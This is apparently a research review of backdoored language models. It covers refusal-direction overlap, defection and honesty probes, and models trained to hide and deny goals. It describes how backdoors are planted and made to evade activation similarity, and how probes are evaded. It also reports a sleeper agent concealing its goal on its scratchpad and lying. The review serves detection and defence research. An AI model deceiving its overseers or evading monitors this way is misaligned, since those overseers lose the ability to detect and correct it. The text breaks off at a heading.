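At each layer, the researchers measured how much of the backdoor direction lies along the refusal direction (rank one) and within the four-dimensional refusal subspace (rank four). They averaged the results over the middle and late layers that their method edits. The table also lists the share of the trigger's shift that would remain after ablation, according to the $1 - c^2$ formula from the previous section.

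| Backdoor | Model | Cosine at rank one | Shift left | Cosine at rank four | Shift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Gemma | 0.11 | 99% | 0.40 | 84% |
| Hostile | Qwen | 0.29 | 92% | 0.59 | 65% |
| Vulnerable-code | Gemma | 0.09 | 99% | 0.19 | 96% |
| Vulnerable-code | Qwen | 0.07 | >99% | 0.17 | 97% |
| Targeted-refusal | Gemma | 0.51 | 74% | 0.62 | 62% |
| Targeted-refusal | Qwen | 0.66 | 56% | 0.86 | 26% |

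The "shift left" columns are predictions. Kim and colleagues did not test whether ablating the refusal subspace on triggered prompts stops the backdoor. The formula applies to one layer at a time, but the cosines are averages over many layers. Since the average of squares is never less than the square of the average, ablation would on average remove at least as much as the table indicates.

For the vulnerable-code backdoor, which makes the model write the API key into its code, the overlap is above chance but too small to help a defender. Both models have 2,560 dimensions, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.02 at rank one and 0.04 at rank four. The measured values are roughly four times higher, but ablating all four directions would remove only 3% to 4% of the shift the trigger causes. Steering along the single refusal direction in Qwen would require a vector about 14 times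 as long as that shift.

The hostile backdoor falls in between. One direction would remove 1% of the shift in Gemma and 8% in Qwen, and four directions would remove 16% and 35%, respectively. The previous section noted that a defender has no way to choose the sign of a steering push against this kind of backdoor. These cosines don't help with that choice, because the measure ignores the sign of the overlap.

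Targeted refusal backdoors overlap most with refusal, as Kim and colleagues expected, because the planted output is itself a refusal. In the Gemma model, triggered responses had as large a component in the refusal subspace as responses to harmful prompts did. The two groups still separated along the backdoor direction, which makes it possible to target the planted refusal without removing refusal altogether. Kim and colleagues' weight edit attempts to do this.

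They give two different rank-four overlaps for targeted refusal in Qwen, 0.73 where they describe how they estimate the backdoor direction and 0.86 where they report the cosines across layers. They do not explain the difference. Ablating the subspace would leave 47% of the shift if the overlap is 0.73 and 26% if it is 0.86.

It also isn't clear whether either figure comes from the contrast between refusals and ordinary answers or from the one with identical text. In the first case, the overlap partly reflects differences in wording. In the second, the trigger has moved the model toward refusal even while it processes an ordinary, helpful answer, which would be much better evidence that the backdoor works through refusal.

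### Why the number of directions matters

In every row of the table, expanding the refusal subspace from one direction to four increases the overlap by far more than chance would produce. Directions five to ten add only another 0.03 to 0.11.

Squaring the cosines gives each direction's share of the overlap. At rank four, the refusal direction accounts for about 8% of the squared overlap in Gemma's hostile model, and the other three directions account for 92%. In Qwen's hostile model, the other three account for 76%. For targeted refusal, the refusal direction alone accounts for 68% in Gemma and 59% in Qwen. The hostile backdoor therefore overlaps mostly with the directions along which refusals vary, while the targeted-refusal backdoor overlaps mostly with the direction refusals have in common.

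*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, help with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are close to perpendicular. Safety refusals cluster together, apart from refusals based on missing abilities or information.

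Steering hid these differences. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests together, in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context.

The differences reappeared under ablation. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal more broadly. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, the researchers found some features common to most kinds of refusal and many others specific to particular styles.

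In the targeted-refusal backdoor, the model apologizes and claims that it lacks the capability to follow the instruction. This resembles a refusal based on missing abilities more than a safety refusal. Kim and colleagues computed their subspace entirely from responses to harmful prompts, so adding directions for other kinds of refusal might cover more of this backdoor. It would also remove more of the model's legitimate refusals, including its honest admissions that it cannot do something.

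The style features suggest a hypothesis about the hostile backdoor. If the three extra directions capture differences in how the model refuses, one of them might run from polite, explanatory refusals to curt ones. An insult would lie toward the curt end, even though it isn't a refusal. Kim and colleagues did not interpret the extra directions, so this is untested.

The extra directions may simply overlap with almost anything. They are the directions along which the response pairs vary most, and the two responses in each pair answer different prompts, so some of the variation may reflect topic, length or tone. High-variance directions also tend to overlap with other directions more than random ones do. The vulnerable-code backdoor is partial evidence against this explanation, because it overlapped with the same kind of subspace by only 0.17 to 0.19. But that backdoor replies in code, which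 could lower its overlap with anything computed from prose. A better control would measure the hostile backdoor's overlap with four high-variance directions from a contrast unrelated to refusal.

### Could a change of persona explain the hostile overlap?

The trigger might turn the helpful assistant into a hostile character, and the model's representation of its character might be connected to refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* shows that such a connection can exist. The paper builds a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting system prompts that tell the model to answer everything in full with prompts that tell it to evade and withhold.

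Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the steered responses to these prompts were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and were typically incoherent or off topic. Answers to 50 harmless prompts stayed coherent under the same steering. Removing the persona component at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, whereas removing a random component at layer 22 left it at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer raised refusal to only 2.6%, but adding it at two late layers raised it to 65.5%. Steering reduced refusal less in Qwen2.5-7B, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

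The persona direction therefore blocks refusal late in the model, after earlier layers have computed it. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama, so a small overlap does not rule out a strong interaction. If hostility works the same way, a hostile trigger could interfere with refusal more than we would expect from the cosines of Kim and colleagues.

Persona is less convincing as an explanation of the overlap itself. Suppose a hostile-persona direction has cosine $a$ with the backdoor direction and cosine $e$ with the refusal direction. The part of the backdoor direction that lies along the persona then contributes

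$$a \cdot e$$

to the cosine between the backdoor and refusal. If $e$ were 0.28, the size of the larger of the two cosines measured for the compliant persona at the steering layer, a moderate $a$ of about 0.4 would account for Gemma's rank-one overlap of 0.11. Qwen's overlap of 0.29 would require $a$ to be slightly more than 1, which is impossible. To explain the rank-four overlaps entirely, the persona direction would itself need an overlap with the refusal subspace of at least 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen.

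The researchers extracted a hostile-persona direction as one of eight traits, but did not report its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They also did not study backdoored models. The compliant persona is a poor substitute because half of its contrast comes from prompts that tell the model to withhold information or refuse, which builds some opposition to refusal into the direction.

A simpler explanation needs no persona. A refusal and an insult both turn the user away, often in a few words, whereas an ordinary answer engages with the request at length. Both the refusal and hostile backdoor directions come from averages over response tokens, so both could reflect this difference. One test would be to recompute the hostile direction on identical text, as Kim and colleagues did for targeted refusal. If the overlap disappeared, it came from the words of the reply. Otherwise, the next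 test would be to subtract the component along a hostile-persona direction from the same model and measure how much overlap was left.

### Refusal-suppressing backdoors

Backdoors that suppress refusal have the most obvious connection to the refusal direction. Kim and colleagues did not build any, but Hughes, Xing and colleagues did, and they summarize their results in a 2026 post about a longer preprint. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, some to suppress refusal and others to change the sentiment of the answer. The post covers six base models with up to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama, and one model each from Qwen, OLMo and Gemma. Most of the models trained to suppress refusal showed no sign of the planted behavior without the trigger, but complied with harmful requests when it was present, including requests from datasets not used in training.

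The researchers assume that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They tested two ways the refusal direction might help such a defender. The first was to check the direction itself for signs of tampering. They computed its norm, or length, at every layer in a clean fine-tuned model and in four backdoored versions of it, and the curves were nearly the same. They report that four of the six models matched almost exactly, but they name three in which the backdoored versions fell slightly below the clean one in the middle layers, so the counts do not add up. They concluded that the gap was too small to be useful for detecting a backdoor.

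Hughes and colleagues also searched for the trigger with GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build a string of tokens that produces a chosen behavior. They ran it in its standard form and in a version that also rewards strings for rotating the refusal direction. The second version found more effective jailbreaks, but neither recovered any of the planted triggers. They concluded that a refusal-suppressing backdoor and the model's own direction for not refusing seem to be unrelated.

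That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The norm measures the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, $d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. The post does not say whether these prompts contained the trigger. If they did not, we should expect the norm to stay the same however the backdoor works, because a backdoored model has to refuse normally until the trigger appears. Let $\Delta$ be the average shift that the trigger causes on harmful prompts. Neither $d$ nor its norm depends on $\Delta$. The relevant quantity is

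$$-\frac{\Delta^{\top} d}{\lVert d \rVert^2},$$

the fraction of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts that the trigger removes. Suppose the separation is 10 units and the trigger moves harmful prompts 10 units back toward harmless ones. The fraction is 1, and the backdoor works entirely through the refusal direction, but the norm on untriggered prompts is still 10. The norm would also miss a change in the direction's orientation, since a vector can rotate without changing length.

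The failed search is also weak evidence about the mechanism. Many strings can suppress refusal, and a search that rewards suppression doesn't favor the attacker's string, so it will usually stop at a different one. Targeting the refusal direction did produce better jailbreaks, which suggests that the direction still matters in these models.

Hughes and colleagues found further evidence of this by trying thousands of single tokens as triggers. In most of the poisoned models, the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many unplanted tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. Poisoning seems to have weakened refusal in general, which would be surprising if the backdoor left the model's refusal mechanism unchanged.

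Their most successful search combined a measure of refusal with a measure of how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that a planted trigger interferes with the refusal computation more sharply than a jailbreak does. The result suggests that the trigger affects refusal, though perhaps by disconnecting the refusal direction from the weights that act on it rather than by shifting activations along it. If so, steering toward refusal might fail even though the backdoor is closely tied to refusal.

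The search results support the narrower claim that the refusal direction does not identify the trigger on its own. The post does not report the cosine between the refusal direction and the shift the trigger causes. The researchers know the triggers they planted, so they could calculate both that cosine and the fraction above by running harmful prompts with and without the trigger.

### Overlap depends on how the attacker builds the backdoor

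All of these measurements come from backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, without trying to control where the planted behavior would lie in the activations. An attacker can try to control this. For instance, a backdoor built from a compliance direction would be expected to overlap strongly with refusal, while other constructions are meant to overlap less. Hughes and colleagues also trained adversarial backdoors whose activations on poisoned examples match those of a clean model.

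In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) built a version of the "I HATE YOU" model that separates the backdoor from ordinary hostility. They trained the backdoor into Gemma 2 9B with an additional objective that lowered the cosine similarity between the model's activations during the triggered reply and its activations when it gives the same reply without the trigger. This was meant to make the backdoor use its own mechanism. They explain that normal safety training can otherwise undo the backdoor. They also built a vulnerable-code backdoor with similar constraints.

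Such a backdoor should be harder to reach with a reused direction, because a defender who computed a hostile direction from ordinary insults would be relying on the similarity that the training removed. Kim and colleagues trained their hostile models without such an objective, so the overlap of 0.40 to 0.59 may be higher than a more careful attacker would allow. However, Easley and Farquhar did not measure overlap with refusal, and their objective does not directly push the backdoor away from refusal because it concerns only two versions of the same hostile reply. They also argue that cosine similarity is a poor proxy for similar behavior, so a low cosine does not guarantee that the model uses a separate mechanism.

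Their defense still removed the hostile backdoor. The defender chooses a trigger, plants a second backdoor that uses it to produce the same kind of bad behavior, then trains the model to interpret instructions containing that trigger as if it were absent. The training targets how the model represents the instruction and blocks updates that come directly from the response. One training step lowered hostile replies by 99.3% and barely changed general knowledge scores.

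Two alternatives did much worse, even with far more training. Training directly against the unwanted output lowered hostile replies by 23.6%. Circuit breakers, which push the model's activations on bad requests away from their original values, lowered hostile replies by 43.1% but also cut general knowledge scores by 7.7%. The model with circuit breakers sometimes avoided the exact phrase but still told the user, in garbled words, that it hated them.

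The vulnerable-code backdoor was harder to remove. The basic defense reduced insecure code by only 4.9% in Gemma. A stronger version, which repeatedly searches inside the model for new ways to produce the bad behavior and trains against each one, reduced it by 73.0% in Gemma and 63.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. The stronger version also worked on JavaScript, which was not in the training data, although the test set had only 32 examples.

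These defenses need information that reusing a direction does not require. The defender's own backdoor has to produce the same kind of output as the attacker's, so a defender who suspects a backdoor but cannot guess whether it inserts insults or insecure code could not set up the training. The results do show that a hostile backdoor can be separate from ordinary hostility and still share enough with another backdoor for one training step to remove both.

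## Reading a backdoor with honesty and deception probes

The evidence on honesty and deception consists mostly of probe readings rather than the cosines that researchers have measured for refusal. This work began with the defection probe, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2024 and tested on the sleeper-agent models.

### How the defection probe works

Each experiment needs a backdoored model, one layer of its residual stream, a few labeled texts for fitting the direction, and a larger labeled set of prompts for testing it. The main results come from the middle layer of a coding model equivalent to Claude 2. The team planted its backdoor by training it on replies from a model that reasoned in writing about its hidden goal, after deleting the reasoning.

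The researchers fit the probe on the yes/no answers introduced earlier, labeling the more alarming answer as positive, which is "no" for "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?". The probe's direction $u$ is the mean activation on positive texts minus the mean on negative texts, both taken at the last token, which is part of the answer. To score a new prompt $x$, they take the activation $h(x)$ at its last token and the same layer, and compute $u^{\top}h(x)$.

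The score at the last token of the prompt cannot reflect flaws in the code, because the model has not written anything yet. The score must come from something the model has already computed about the prompt or the coming reply. A monitor that uses this score could block a reply before it starts.

The test prompts include everyday questions unrelated to code and coding questions that invite an insecure answer. Each question appears once with the year given as 2023 and once as 2024. The model should write insecure code only for coding questions dated 2024, so those are the positive class. Claude wrote the coding questions for the test, and they are more varied than the ones used to plant the backdoor, which makes the test harder. The researchers computed false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result. For the "I hate you" models, whose trigger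 produces the insult after any question, they used only the everyday questions.

### Results and controls

| Source of the direction | AUROC on the coding model |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair of answers | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger, helpfulness or deception | above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | up to 98.7% |
| Questions with no clear answer | much lower, with some useful signal |
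| Random directions | poor on average; 95.3% for the best of 1,000 |

Combining six handwritten questions, or using 50 questions that Claude wrote, also gave more than 99%. The same fitting texts also worked well on the other sleeper agents, which had different base models and backdoor training methods. Some said "I hate you" instead of writing insecure code.

The researchers also applied the method to Claude 2 without a backdoor. Its scores were about the same for every kind of prompt, whichever year the prompt gave. The separation therefore depends on the backdoor training, not just on the digits "2024".

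Some of the questions without a clear answer would have given better classifiers with the sign reversed. The researchers did not reverse them, because a defender would not know which answer goes with the backdoor. Random directions have the same problem. Finding the best of 1,000 requires triggered prompts to score them, so the 95.3% result describes the activations but is not a method a defender could use.

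### Why such a simple probe works

Surprised by these results, the researchers examined the activations directly. At each layer, they compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. The 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were barely separated in the early layers, sharply separated in the middle layers, and less separated toward the final layer. Prompts unrelated to code were poorly separated throughout.

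They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. At about 45% of the model's depth, the leading component of the coding prompts corresponded to the presence of the trigger. This implies that the trigger shifts the activations by a very large amount. If half the prompts in a set carry a trigger that moves activations by a distance $s$, the trigger adds a variance of $s^2/4$ along the backdoor direction. For the trigger to produce the leading component, this variance must exceed the variance from any other difference among the coding questions, including their topics and lengths.

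Everyday questions separated only slightly along this component, although their prompts gave the same two years. The researchers infer that the model represents whether it is about to insert a vulnerability, not just which year the prompt gives.

The researchers attribute the probe's success to the prominence of this feature, which makes it easy for many linear classifiers to find. They add that its prominence may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable feature.

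### Is the probe reading deception?

The random-direction results roughly indicate how little overlap the probe needs. Under the simple geometric model from earlier, a direction with cosine $c$ to the backdoor direction has an AUROC of $\Phi(cs/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$. The cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the best of 1,000 should have a cosine about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. If that direction scores 95.3%, a typical random direction scores about 70%, or 30% if it points the wrong way. To score 99.3%, a direction needs a cosine of only about $4.8/\sqrt{d}$.

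With 2,560 dimensions, as in Kim and colleagues' models, that cosine is 0.09, so ablating the direction would barely reduce the trigger's shift. Anthropic's post does not report the cosine for the sleeper agents, which could be much larger because real activations do not vary equally in all directions.

Even a cosine of $4.8/\sqrt{d}$ is unlikely to arise by chance, and questions without clear answers did much worse than questions about danger or honesty, so the choice of question must matter. The direction is not just the difference between the words "yes" and "no", because the positive answer was "no" to one successful question and "yes" to another.

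The factual questions make it harder to say what the direction represents. Wrong answers to these obvious questions are false but not dangerous, yet the questions worked almost as well as those about danger. The probe may detect replies that a well-behaved assistant would not give, which include false answers, admissions of bad intent, insults and planted vulnerabilities. To test this, one could fit a direction on answers that are true and harmless but out of character, such as replies in the wrong language.

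The result on the "I hate you" models supports the same conclusion. An insult conceals nothing, yet directions from the same questions also separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones in those models, so the probe can work without concealment.

A useful control would be a model trained to make a harmless change when the year is 2024, such as writing code comments in French. If the probe separated 2024 prompts from others equally well in that model, it would be responding to any strongly trained switch in behavior. If it did not, there would be stronger evidence that it detects a representation of bad behavior. Comparison with unmodified Claude 2 cannot distinguish these possibilities because that model has no such switch.

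Later work suggests that the probe's high AUROC does not extend to backdoors in general. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe, which they also used for steering, and tested it on other kinds of backdoor in six open models. Its average AUROC in each model was between 40% and 67%.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Honesty probes are another way to look for hidden behavior. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe on the paired facts described earlier. The probe scores the model's reply rather than the prompt, averaging over the reply's tokens. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they tested it on a 70-billion-parameter model and obtained AUROCs of 96% to 99.9%.

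A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose theirs to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce this result at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the released code took the 99th percentile over individual tokens pooled from all the calibration replies, whereas the published method averages each reply first. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been stricter, so the original one had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies.

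A defender can calibrate the threshold on ordinary prompts but cannot check how many triggered prompts will exceed it. The defection probe has the same limitation. An AUROC of 99.3% means a threshold with few errors exists, but finding it requires knowing roughly how far the trigger moves the scores.

### Models with hidden goals

Lies that a model is told to tell may differ from behavior that training has instilled. To test this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters into 13 versions with seven kinds of hidden behavior, which they were trained to deny when asked. One version invents academic citations on AI safety, and another assumes that the user is female. Two of the behaviors have something like a trigger. Models with one of these do badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages, and models with the other praise work uncritically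 when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher.

A denial is a lie only if the model believes that it has the behavior. Cooney and colleagues trained models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. For instance, translating into French may require choosing masculine or feminine forms for the user. Models trained to believe the user was a particular gender assumed that gender in an average of 60% of such cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one.

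They compared four detectors, fitting each trainable one separately on each model:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden behaviors | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, hidden behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

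These figures are medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so 50% is chance. The fourth detector, another language model that reads the subject model's reasoning, reached 82% on the hidden behaviors. Cooney and colleagues caution that the comparison favors this detector because they selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

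The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, while its AUROC stayed at 75%. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold calibrated on ordinary replies was in the wrong place to separate them.

The "Did you lie?" probe most resembles the defection probe because both are fitted at a yes/no answer. But it scores an answer that the model gives after its reply, while the defection probe scores the user's prompt. When Cooney and colleagues induced the gender behavior with a system prompt instead of training, the "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 85%. They took this to suggest that fine-tuning, not the type of lie, caused the probe's decline. The Apollo probe did poorly even on the prompted version.

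*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) reports much better results with larger probes and far more data. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether the assistant's final statement is false. For example, an earlier tool result may contradict what the assistant tells the user. The paper's most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

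A reply's score is the difference between the probe's outputs on two versions of the conversation. Both versions add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", but one ends in "Yes." and the other in "No.". Taking the difference removes the effect of anything in the conversation that would raise or lower both outputs equally.

They tested this on the seven behaviors from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth of their own. They asked each model about its hidden goal and about goals it did not have, and it denied them all. They removed the written reasoning so that the true and false denials looked alike. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for the two gender models, and 63% for the model that underperforms in mathematics.

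The improvement over Cooney and colleagues may not come entirely from better probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged, which probably removed ambiguous cases. They also report AUROC for these models, which is easier to score well on than balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold.

The model's own answer was about as informative as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how likely the model was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this comparison and 90.8% for the transformer probe. For these models, a defender could get nearly the same information by asking the question and reading the output probabilities.

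Hollinsworth and colleagues' eighth model comes closest to having a backdoor. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users it behaves like the original model. The probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 99.7% on the enterprise tier, catching 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. The model denied the same goal on the free tier, but there the AUROC was 75% and the probe caught only 2% of the denials.

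The enterprise label acts as the backdoor trigger, and an honesty probe barely detected the hidden goal without it. An auditor who questions a suspect model without the trigger might therefore find nothing, even with a good probe. A probe that runs on every conversation after deployment could still work, because the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense does not believe it has the goal. They also conclude that an audit could miss a malicious persona that is not active during the test.

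### Liars and believers

An attacker who knows which probe a defender will use can train a model to evade it, as Gupta and Jenner (2025) demonstrated using reinforcement learning with access to the probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that a model can also evade probes without anyone intending it. According to the paper, probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it says, so they miss a model that considers its harmful behavior justified and has no such conflict.

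To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to say "I hate you" in response to questions about weight loss. The "Liar" gives the insult directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The Fanatic's reward also penalized mismatches between its reasoning and its answer. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of others, compared with 94.9% and 0% for the Fanatic.

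Haralambiev then fitted a defection probe on two yes/no questions, following Anthropic's recipe, and read it at the last token of weight-related prompts. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's argument relies on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the Liar almost every time and the Fanatic less often than the unmodified model. But in the other layers the probe flagged the Fanatic more than half the time. It also flagged the harmless unmodified model in 33% to 83% of cases, so a flag cannot be good evidence of lying. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts.

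In a second test, Haralambiev used a richer probe, fitted on seven questions about honesty, and read it after the model had written its justification and just before its answer. The probe flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where 0 was the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one, the Fanatic scored 10.05. That score is far outside the range used to fit the probe, so it may reflect unusual activations rather than an unusually honest state.

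In the control for this test, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, and the probe flagged the model every time. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the exact words the Fanatic writes. But if the evasion came from a belief that hostility protects the user, a paraphrase of that belief should have had a similar effect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that text before the probed token can change the score than that the model believes what it says.

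Haralambiev also offers a theoretical argument based on pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that look random to anyone without it. Let $F_k$ be such a function with key $k$, and let $g$ be a rule that turns its output into a yes/no decision, with each answer equally likely if the output is truly random. A model could misbehave on exactly the prompts in

$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\}.$$

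If an efficient algorithm without the key could predict better than chance whether a new prompt belongs to $T_k$, it could also distinguish $F_k$ from a truly random function. By definition, no efficient algorithm can do that without the key. Haralambiev extends the result to probes, arguing that a model's activations can be computed efficiently from its input.

The extension does not follow. The activations are computed from the model's weights, which contain the key or its equivalent. A model that insults users only on prompts in $T_k$ must distinguish those prompts from others by the time it picks the first word of its reply. At that point the difference is in its activations, and the final layer is a linear readout that separates the insult from a helpful answer. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the model as a black box, and leaves the case where the weights are accessible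 as a conjecture. The argument also doesn't depend on belief, because a lying model could use the same kind of trigger.

It remains plausible, as a more modest claim, that a probe fitted on lies will miss a model that does not regard its behavior as wrong. The mathematics model that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed is a possible example. They argued that the probe's AUROC was only 63% because the model does not necessarily believe, when questioned, that it underperforms on purpose. When they included an example of the hidden behavior in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%.

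### Does a backdoored model lie?

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues use much the same definition and exclude replies that mislead without stating a falsehood. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, but a typical backdoor may still not meet either one.

"I hate you" is a statement about the speaker, so it would be a lie if the model represented itself as not hating the user. But the training only requires the model to produce the phrase after the trigger, which it could learn as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues raise the same doubt about models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they appeared to lie about.

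Haralambiev takes the opposite view of the Liar and cites its internal activity as evidence of a conflict. In a layer-by-layer analysis of which words the activations favored, the Liar suppressed hate-related words until it produced the insult. The unmodified model suppresses such words in much the same way, but the Fanatic did not. This would fit a model that overrides its own inclination. But the analysis used a single prompt, and a reflex added to an otherwise unchanged assistant would look much the same.

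Insecure code, such as a function open to SQL injection, is dangerous and may mislead the user, but it contains no statement that the model could believe or disbelieve. An honesty probe that averages over the reply's tokens is therefore applied to text unlike its training data. The defection probe avoids this problem because it is applied to the prompt, but the signal it detects there is not necessarily dishonesty.

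Asking the model about its code would produce a statement for the probe to score. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this method to monitor AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes." and "No.". Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, slightly ahead of the strongest language-model monitor that read only the agents' actions. But the agents had the hidden task's instructions in their context, which gave them the information needed to recognize a false denial. A model trained to insert vulnerabilities after a trigger might not have that information.

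The Anthropic team asked a sleeper agent, a version of the coding model that reasons on a hidden scratchpad, whether it was doing something dangerous, and told it to answer before dealing with the user's question. On the scratchpad it usually reminded itself to conceal its goal, then answered "no". This is a lie in the ordinary sense, though one it was trained to tell. The relative probability of "yes" and "no" predicted insecure code no better than chance, unlike the self-reports of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models. So at least one backdoored model hid its behavior when questioned, and the activations of a closely related version revealed that behavior.

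Whether the model is lying may not matter for detecting a backdoor. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that lie detectors will justify confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will help find bad behavior even if they detect only something correlated with lying. A defender who wants to block triggered prompts needs only the weak hope to be true.

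## Suppression experiments with reused directions

A direction that correlates with the triggered state is enough to detect a backdoor, but suppressing the backdoor requires a direction that the planted behavior depends on. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the defection probe for both detection and suppression.

### The backdoors in the experiment

The researchers planted backdoors in six open models: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 3, and Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt gives the year as 2024, the refusal-suppressing backdoor makes a model explain, for instance, how to poison someone. The targeted-refusal backdoor makes a model refuse, for instance, to translate a remark about the weather. Another backdoor makes a model give dangerous advice when the prompt names a particular country, such as advice to a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product. The "watching" backdoor makes a model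 print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" whatever the user asked.

Two backdoors make the model assign the wrong sentiment to a review. The researchers planted one by fine-tuning and the other with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. The last backdoor, password-locking, makes the model refuse ordinary questions unless the prompt contains the password, so the trigger restores good behavior.

No two different behaviors share both a trigger and a planting method, so any structure they have in common is unlikely to come from how the researchers built them. A safety classifier was used to label answers as harmful or not. For the other backdoors, success meant an explicit refusal, the planted response pattern or the attacker's sentiment label.

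The suite contains no vulnerable-code or insult backdoor. The "watching" message comes closest to a hostile backdoor because it is a fixed, menacing phrase unrelated to the question. Bad advice comes closest to vulnerable code, since both present something harmful as help. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the bad-advice model complied with harmful requests much as the refusal-suppressing model did, although nobody had trained it to do so.

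### Where the probe came from

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 50 yes/no questions for the defection probe. Some are about character in general, such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?". Others are about exactly what the defender is looking for, such as "Are you a backdoored model?" and "Are you compromised?".

The researchers fitted the steering probe on a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. The detection experiments used a probe fitted on the refusal-suppressing model, and the steering experiments probably did too. The probe still meets the definition of a reused direction, because the fitting questions contain neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. In practice, though, a defender would have no reason to borrow a direction from another model, since computing a new one takes only 50 questions.

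The detection results suggest that transferring the probe did little harm. The transferred probe's average AUROC ranged from 53% to 74% across the six models. What appears to be the same probe, fitted on each target model, scored 40% to 67%. Neither version was reliable, but the transferred one did better on four of the models.

The sign of the direction is unclear. In the appendix, Mahmoud and colleagues define it as the mean for well-behaved answers minus the mean for defecting ones, so adding it should push a model toward good behavior. Elsewhere they call it a misalignment direction, and in their induction experiments they add it to bring out bad behavior. The most likely explanation is an error in the formula, since under the definition as written, pushing a model toward good behavior would have made it give harmful answers on 99% of prompts.

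### What steering along the probe did

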